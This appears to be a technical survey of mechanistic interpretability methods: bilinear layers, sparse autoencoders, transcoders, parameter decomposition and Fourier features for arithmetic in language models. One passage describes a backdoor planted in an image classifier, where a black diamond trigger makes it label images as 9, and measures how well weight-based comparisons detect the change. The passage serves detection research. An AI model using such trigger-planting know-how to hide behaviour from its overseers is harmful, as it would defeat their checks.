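$$(x_1+2x_2)(2x_1+x_2) = 2.25\,(x_1+x_2)^2 - 0.25\,(x_1-x_2)^2$$

For the input (2, 0), both sides equal 8. Keeping only the larger eigenvalue gives 9, a fair approximation. For (1, −1), however, it gives 0, while the true output is −1.

Such a layer has no preferred set of neurons, because different sets can compute the same function. For example, since $x_1^2+x_2^2$ equals $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$, two neurons that square $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be replaced by two that square their sum and difference. ReLU neurons can only be reordered and rescaled. Both pairs of squaring neurons have the same interaction matrix, just as different choices of $W_O$ and $W_V$ in an attention head can give the same product $W_O W_V$.

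The decomposition also applies to modular addition. Let the layer receive the sum of the two one-hot vectors, and let the interaction matrix for answer c have the entry $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ in row a and column b. This entry equals

$$\cos\!\big(w(a-\tfrac c2)\big)\cos\!\big(w(b-\tfrac c2)\big) - \sin\!\big(w(a-\tfrac c2)\big)\sin\!\big(w(b-\tfrac c2)\big)$$

so the matrix has only two non-zero eigenvalues, P/2 and −P/2, and its eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine. With five key frequencies there would be ten eigenvectors for each answer, out of a possible 113. But if all five frequencies had the same strength, their eigenvalues would be tied, and any mixture of the five cosines would also be an eigenvector. Someone who decomposed the matrix for a single answer would then not find the separate frequencies.

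### Digits, clothes and the word "not"

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Only a few eigenvalues for each class were large. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal top stroke in slightly different places, and the next two respond to the bottom part. An eigenvector with a large negative eigenvalue responds to a curve in the top right, where a 5 has a straight line. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01 per cent.

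The eigenvectors also revealed a fault in models trained without added noise. Some eigenvectors had large values at pixels on the edge of the image, which digits rarely reach. Pearce and colleagues used this to design patterns, without running the model, that made it misclassify images.

One task with a known answer came from a public interpretability challenge, which had asked researchers to find the rule behind an image classifier. The classifier labels an image "true" if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. In a bilinear network trained on this rule, one eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue and closely matched the hidden picture. Squaring suits this rule unusually well because it gives the same value for a pattern and its negative. The method also does not work on the architecture used in the challenge, so the result applies to a new network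 rather than the original classifier.

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs and 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. The middle layers of a deep model have no ready-made list of meaningful outputs, so the researchers took output directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe activations with a few active features at a time. One feature in the fourth layer is active after words such as "not" and "never" and raises the logits of positive words such as "good". Its interaction matrix has large entries for a negation feature paired with a feature for negative words, but hardly any for either feature paired with itself.

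This is a product of two inputs, $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. As a quadratic form, it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The measured matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only these two has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

In this model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 with the activation for most features, measured on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to about 56 per cent of the variance, far below the figures for modular addition. The result depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. In one experiment, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error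 fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The simplicity of these features is therefore not a property of the MLP weights alone, and choosing the features still requires data.

### The cost of giving up the activation function

Pearce and colleagues compared the loss of small language models that used three kinds of MLP. ReGLU is a gated layer like SwiGLU, but with ReLU as its activation function.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
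|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6 per cent fewer passes to match the bilinear model's final loss, but each pass took longer. The bilinear model's disadvantage therefore matters mainly when data is scarce.

Existing models can also be converted. SwiGLU's activation function is $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, which becomes x/2 at β = 0. Pearce and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens, gradually lowering β to zero over the first 120 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained the same way with its activation function unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking.

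Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained stacks of one to four bilinear layers to classify photographs of house numbers. At every depth, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower than that of ReLU networks, although the researchers describe it as equal. They could remove about 70 per cent of the three-layer network's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. In the first two layers of that network, interactions with the constant input made up about 90 per cent of the size of the interaction matrices. A product with a constant is linear, so most of the non-linear computation took place in the last layer.

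### Attention without softmax

Turning a whole transformer into a polynomial also requires replacing the softmax. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses bilinear attention, in which each head computes two sets of raw scores and multiplies them entry by entry. Each score is a product of two stream vectors, so multiplying two scores and the value vector gives a polynomial of degree 5.

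With this change, the weight on an earlier token depends only on that token, the present token and their positions, not on the other tokens in the context. A one-layer attention-only model of this kind, without normalisation, is therefore exactly a sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams. For the same reason, it cannot handle Shlegeris's four strings, which two softmax heads can solve.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, tested how well such networks perform in language models with about 500 million parameters. The version with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4 per cent more batches of text than the standard version to reach the same loss. It also had about 10 per cent more parameters, and Riggs assumed that both versions run equally fast per step. Allowing for such uncertainties, Riggs estimates that the bilinear version is between 15 per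 cent worse and 10 per cent better. Smaller bilinear models did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax models of that size.

A layer with bilinear attention and a bilinear MLP computes a polynomial of degree 10, and two such layers compute one of degree 100. These polynomials have too many coefficients to list, but we can answer some questions without listing them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute how similar two models are by working through the weights one layer at a time. Their measure is based on the average dot product of the two models' outputs over normally distributed random inputs, which has an exact formula for polynomials. The measure equals 1 only if one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

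They tested this measure on a backdoor. During training on house numbers, they relabelled every image containing a small black diamond as a 9. The final model classified images with the diamond as a 9 96 per cent of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81 per cent. The table shows how clearly each method separated models saved before the change from those saved after it, measured as the average similarity within the two groups minus the similarity between them.

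| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Comparison of the polynomials | 0.24 |
| The same, for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last method works best but requires knowing the trigger. Comparing polynomials doesn't require knowing the trigger, only having an earlier, clean copy of the model. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also concede that they have stronger support for detecting a change than for tracing it to particular components.

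They also trained a single bilinear layer on modular addition. Its polynomial kept changing after the layer reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

### What remains non-linear and what carries over to ReLU

Pearce and colleagues' language models keep softmax attention, so the exact algebra applies only within each MLP. Riggs's models replace the softmax but still normalise the queries and keys, which is not a polynomial step. They also use RMSNorm, which Riggs says can be made to fit the framework. Dooms and colleagues avoid the normalisation problem by dividing all inputs by the same average size, which they fold into the weights after training.

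*TensorLens* (2026) instead writes an ordinary transformer, including its softmax and activation functions, as one large linear operator. This operator changes with every input, much like the recorded attention patterns of Elhage and colleagues, so it describes the computation for only one input at a time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds little other work of this kind and ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

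For modular addition, the findings also apply fairly well to ReLU networks, since Gromov's weights work in wide ReLU networks and He and colleagues could replace ReLU with squaring in their networks.

There is much less evidence for language models. Nobody can compute an exact interaction matrix for a ReLU layer, because ReLU is not a polynomial. The TinyLlama experiment shows that a SwiGLU model can become bilinear with a modest increase in loss, but it does not show that the converted model computes its answers in the same way as before. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead describes a model's activations with quadratic features, which researchers can analyse from the autoencoder's weights. This requires no change to the model, but it describes what the activations represent, not how a ReLU layer computes them.

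## ReLU neurons in models trained on text

Most neurons in the modular-addition transformer have a single frequency, so a few numbers describe each one. Neurons in language models are much harder to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model that they trained on 100 billion tokens from The Pile. It is the same size as the modular-addition transformer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers and 512 ReLU neurons.

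The algebra on either side of the neurons is the same as before. With attention held fixed, the pre-activations are an affine function of the tokens, apart from layer normalisation. The neuron-logit map $W_L$ takes the activations to the logits. In an attention-only text model, tables of such maps describe everything except the attention patterns. Here they also leave the neurons unexplained, because nobody can say what the 512 activations mean.

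### Why one neuron responds to unrelated inputs

One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each property. Bricken and colleagues call these properties features.

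Four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Every neuron then responds to three unrelated features, but the active pair still identifies the feature. This fails when several features are active at once. For example, the features for pairs 1-2 and 3-4 together activate all four neurons, and so do the features for pairs 1-3 and 2-4. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as different languages.

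Bricken and colleagues also found a reason for polysemantic neurons that does not involve superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts that each require a different next token. If the neuron is on in one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The researchers had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that changing the architecture would not solve the problem, so they decomposed the activations of an ordinary trained model instead.

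### Rewriting the activations as a sum of features

Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that takes the list of neuron activations $n$ and reconstructs it as

$$n \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^\top(n-b)+c_i\big)$$

Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ of length 1, a fixed combination of the 512 neurons. Its activation $f_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. The encoder vector $e_i$ and the constant $c_i$ determine when the feature is active, and $b$ is a shared offset. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_i f_i$, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. Without the penalty, 512 features that each copied one neuron would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them.

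The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 features, eight for each neuron. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors. Of these features, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million.

One member of the team rated features and neurons, without knowing which were which, on how well an interpretation fitted their activations at different strengths. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the rater could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. The sample was small, with 162 features and neurons in total. An automated test on the logits gave a smaller difference. Given a written explanation of a feature or neuron, Anthropic's model Claude had to decide whether it raised the logit of a particular token. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features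 and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### From a feature to the logits

In a one-layer model, only the final layer normalisation separates the neurons from the logits. We can fold its linear parts into the neuron-logit map, which becomes $W_L = W_U D_\gamma C\,W_{out}$, where $C$ subtracts the mean and $D_\gamma$ applies the learned scales. Substituting the sum of features for $n$ gives

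$$W_L\,n \approx W_L\,b + \sum_i f_i\,(W_L\,d_i)$$

The vector $W_L d_i$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, which Bricken and colleagues call the feature's logit weights. Doubling $f_i$ doubles the feature's contribution to every logit, except that the normalisation divides everything by $\sigma(x)$, which depends on the whole stream. In a deeper model, later layers would also process the feature before it reached the logits.

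The logit weights are independent evidence about a feature, because the autoencoder is trained without $W_L$ or the model's predictions. If a feature is active on a certain kind of text and also raises the logits of the tokens that continue that text, the match can't come from the autoencoder's training objective.

### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues tested this on a feature that responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25 per cent for the weakest activations to 98 per cent for activations above 5.

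The feature is inactive on some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-" (the definite article), where another feature is active instead. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the feature usually responds only to the second. Its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic test for Arabic script over 40 million tokens.

Most of the feature's logit weights are close to zero. A small, clearly separate group of tokens has much higher weights. These tokens are Arabic characters or the tokens that begin them. The feature therefore tends to be active at the end of one Arabic character and to predict the start of the next.

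To check this, the researchers subtracted $f_i d_i$ from the neuron activations and ran the rest of the model. The Arabic tokens that followed became less likely, while punctuation shared with other scripts, such as the full stop, became more likely. The researchers also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while fixing the feature at its highest observed value, and the generated text again fitted their interpretation.

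No single neuron does what this feature does. The feature's direction has 27 entries with an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest of these are negative. The researchers looked at the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activation is most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

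A second model, trained from a different random seed, has a feature whose activations correlate at 0.91 with those of the first model's feature. The correlation between the two features' logit weights is only 0.23. Both features raise the logits of Arabic tokens, but their many small weights on other tokens are barely correlated. Bricken and colleagues attribute these small weights to interference between features in superposition. Some interference is unavoidable, because the logit weights of all 4,096 features pass through a stream of only 128 numbers.

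Bricken and colleagues say they chose the Arabic feature and three others because these features are unusually easy to test. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### The missing loss and the path into a feature

When the researchers replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose 21 per cent as much as it would if the MLP were removed. The 4,096 features thus recover 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss, and a dictionary of 131,072 features recovers 94.5 per cent.

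The larger dictionary has as many features as the MLP has weights, since $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ together contain 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 numbers. Describing the MLP with this dictionary therefore takes more numbers than listing its weights. The dictionary's benefit, if any, is that only a few features are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues warn that the percentage may be misleading, because they expect each further reduction in the missing loss to require more and more rare features.

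Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, has one feature in a dictionary of 512 and three in one of 4,096. One of the three responds mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers suspect there may be no single correct number of features.

The reconstruction error is also an imperfect measure of how much the autoencoder's errors affect the output. $W_{out}$ maps 512 activations to 128 numbers, so at least 384 dimensions of the activation vector have no effect on the logits, but the autoencoder's training penalises errors in all 512 dimensions equally.

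The autoencoder leaves a larger gap on the input side. It describes activations that the model has already computed, after the ReLU. Written out from the stream vector $x'$, and leaving aside the layer normalisation before the MLP, a feature is

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^\top(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x'+b_{in})-b)+c_i\big)$$

The inner ReLU prevents $e_i^\top$ and $W_{in}$ from combining into one matrix, so no table can list how much each token contributes to a feature. For example, in a neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$, where $u$ and $v$ come from two different tokens, raising $u$ from 0 to 1 has no effect if $v = 0$ but raises the activation by 1 if $v = 1$. One token's contribution therefore depends on the others, and a feature may combine dozens of such neurons.

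### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole MLP, not just describing its activations. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it, a transcoder takes the MLP's input and approximates its output as a sparse sum of feature vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{dec}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc})+b_{dec}$$

A transcoder has the same form as a ReLU MLP but many more units, few of which are active on any token. Training minimises the squared error of its output plus a penalty on the feature activations.

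Each feature's input is now a linear function of the stream. In a one-layer model with fixed attention, $W_{enc}W_OW_VW_E$ is a table of what each attended token contributes to each feature, and $W_U W_{dec}$ is a table of what each feature contributes to each logit. Apart from normalisation, the only non-linearity between the two tables is one ReLU per feature. The linear and non-linear parts therefore separate as they do in the adding model, with features in place of neurons.

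For deeper models, researchers also use cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these take the input of one MLP and are trained jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. The paper uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each.

The main weakness of this approach is that a transcoder can produce the right outputs in a different way from the MLP. Suppose two entries of the input, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the training text. An MLP that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and a transcoder that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ then agree on every example, but the transcoder doesn't capture the effect of changing $x_1$ alone.

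### Transcoder features that match single neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested for such mismatches in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared Jacobians, which are matrices of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a ReLU MLP, the Jacobian is $W_{out}W_{in}$ with the inactive neurons left out, so it is the linear map that the MLP applies near a given input. The models in the study have gated neurons like those in SwiGLU, but their Jacobians can be compared in the same way.

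In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that they were equal up to scale. Most of this similarity came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both point in almost the same direction as those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. These features alone gave a similarity of about 0.3, and all the others together gave only 0.05.

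In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 5.9 to 37.1 per cent of the dictionary's features but 57.9 to 82.8 per cent of all feature activations. They are rare in early layers.

The other features also depend more on the random seed. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 256,000 features each on the same layer, only about 20,400 features in one had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, the number of matches rose only to 22,000. This is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron directions, counting positive and negative activations separately, but more than half of the 22,000 matched features did not meet the definition of a neuron feature.

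The paper also tested neurons as a replacement for transcoders. The researchers kept only the strongest neuron activations on each token and passed the MLP's output through an extra trained matrix. This model matched the original model's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. This suggests that part of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the extra matrix was trained partly to match the predictions, while the standard transcoder loss includes only reconstruction and sparsity.

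Single neurons are still not easy to interpret, despite these results. A neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as those of a transcoder feature, but its weaker activations were less coherent. Transcoders were also much better at finding features for specific pairs of words. For 75.6 per cent of 1,500 such pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair, compared with almost none for neurons. Gemma 3 4B uses three polysemantic neurons to help translate the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder combines neurons into features that respond only to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features.

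Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature is clearly not a copy of a neuron, and Neel Nanda found few copies when he repeated their method on a one-layer model with GELU. A single neuron accounted well for 4 per cent of the features, two to ten neurons accounted for another 4 per cent, and the remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons. The findings are compatible, since a model with 512 neurons is more likely to share them among features than a layer with 10,240. Depth and gated neurons could also contribute to the difference, and none of these studies varied neuron count, depth and gating separately.

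### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from a model's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to look for a model's mechanisms if training encodes them there. The earliest method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a more practical version and tested it on small models, including toy models whose mechanisms were known.

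Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers, 67 million parameters and GELU neurons. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\,v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction $v_c$ of its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. A singular value decomposition also has this form, but here a matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and they are trained so that the model needs as few as possible on each token. A separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each position.

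Removing all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents together is not a strict enough test of whether they are unnecessary, because their effects can cancel. If one adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 5. The method therefore scales these subcomponents by random factors between 0 and 1 during training, and also searches for the factors that change the output most.

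About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use across the 24 matrices, and on average 205 of them were necessary at each position. The table gives the loss of the resulting model, without the remainder. The last column shows when in training the original model had the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
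| Unnecessary subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unnecessary subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |

An increase of 0.23 in the loss is enough to take the model back to an early stage of its training. The decomposition also fails under a determined search for harmful factors. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions have moved from the original model's, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but agree that the decomposition is not at all robust to the longer search.

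They compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. For the same number of active subcomponents or parameters, their decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when they trained both on the same objectives, though the transcoders performed worse when the test objective differed from the training objective. Subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and split into near-duplicates less.

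Parameter decomposition splits the linear maps on either side of the neurons into subcomponents. It keeps the original activation function, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP with something simpler, so the non-linear step still has to be explained. If two subcomponents of $W_{in}$ contribute $p$ and $q$ to a neuron's pre-activation, the neuron computes $\mathrm{GELU}(p+q)$, which is not the sum of $\mathrm{GELU}(p)$ and $\mathrm{GELU}(q)$. The neuron's output therefore depends on which subcomponents are active together. Bushnaq and colleagues report only a preliminary investigation of these interactions.

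### Waves in models that add ordinary numbers

Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison with the adding model. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 48-layer model GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.74 per cent of unseen questions correctly. They multiplied the output of each attention layer and MLP by the unembedding matrix, then wrote the resulting logits for the numbers 0 to 520 as a sum of waves.

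The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 distinguishes even from odd numbers, and waves of periods 5 and 2.5 depend only on the remainder after division by 5. Together these determine the last digit. The sum 15 + 93 is even and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, so it must end in 8. Long waves, with periods up to 520, narrow the answer to numbers of roughly the right size, which separates 108 from 98 and 118. The adding model does not need this step, because its answers wrap around.

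Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

They conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly determines its last digit. The table also shows that the MLPs' short waves can substitute for those in attention. Removing the short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when attention is intact, but by 51 points when they are already missing from attention.

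This need not conflict with the finding that attention does little of the multiplication in the adding model, because a layer can write a wave in a + b without having computed it. An attention layer can copy a result that an earlier MLP stored in directions the unembedding does not read, and the filter would not remove the result from those directions.

The waves seem to come from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random weights had no strong short waves and reached 94.4 per cent accuracy. The smallest GPT-2 reached only 54 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent with number embeddings from a pretrained model. The embeddings therefore help, but the waves in them may not be the reason, since pretrained embeddings contain other information too.

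*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found similar waves in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which adds numbers below 100 with 98 per cent accuracy. The paper cautions that its Fourier results depend on how many numbers the analysis includes. It also found that the representations of two numbers keep getting farther apart as the difference between the numbers grows, so the models must represent numbers with more than periodic waves.

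### Peaks in the spectrum without usable remainders

All four researchers from the GPT-2-XL study later qualified this kind of evidence in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system they examined, including older word embeddings that don't use a transformer. The peaks appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because round numbers are more common.

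They prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading off a remainder with a linear classifier. A one-dimensional embedding illustrates the idea of the proof. Write each number as $n = 2m + r$, where $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and let its embedding be $r + Bm$. If $B$ is 0.001, the even numbers from 0 to 999 all lie below 0.5 and the odd ones at 1 or above, so a threshold separates them. If $B$ is 1, the even numbers take the values 0 to 499 and the odd ones 1 to 500. The averages of the two groups still differ by 1, which produces a peak at period 2, but the best threshold classifies only 501 of the 1,000 numbers correctly.

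The difference also occurs in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. Each model had about 300 million parameters. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10, but a linear classifier predicted a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings no better than chance. For the transformer's embeddings, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a randomly drawn one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks remained but the classifier fell to chance.

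Fu and colleagues include the original studies of the adding model and GPT-2-XL among those that inferred modular structure from such peaks. Their objection is sound for embeddings, but both studies also changed the waves inside the models and measured the effect on the models' answers. A harmless by-product of word frequencies could not explain that effect.

### The neurons that add in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced addition to particular neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for plain sums, then converts 14 to February in later layers. Unlike the adding model, which adds modulo 113, Llama does not add modulo 12, even though months form a circle in its representations.

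The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for some questions about twenty months after October, this procedure still recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

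The MLP of layer 18 combines the numbers. Just before this MLP, the researchers could swap the month or the number of months separately and change the answer as expected in more than 95 per cent of cases. Just after it, they could no longer do this reliably, but they could swap the result.

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, were found to take part in addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Each neuron writes to the cosine and sine of one period, so the neurons fall into groups much like those of the adding model. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and other divisors of 100, not 12 or 7. The adding model's frequencies can vary with the random seed because its numbers can be relabelled, but decimal notation removes that freedom.

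The researchers fitted directions for these waves on plain sums, then used the same directions to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which they take as a sign that the waves alone may not fully determine the later computation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same 28 neurons in three published transcoders. Most of the transcoder features that write to the relevant directions were copies of these neurons. Removing the copies' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. None of the other features had a strong effect.
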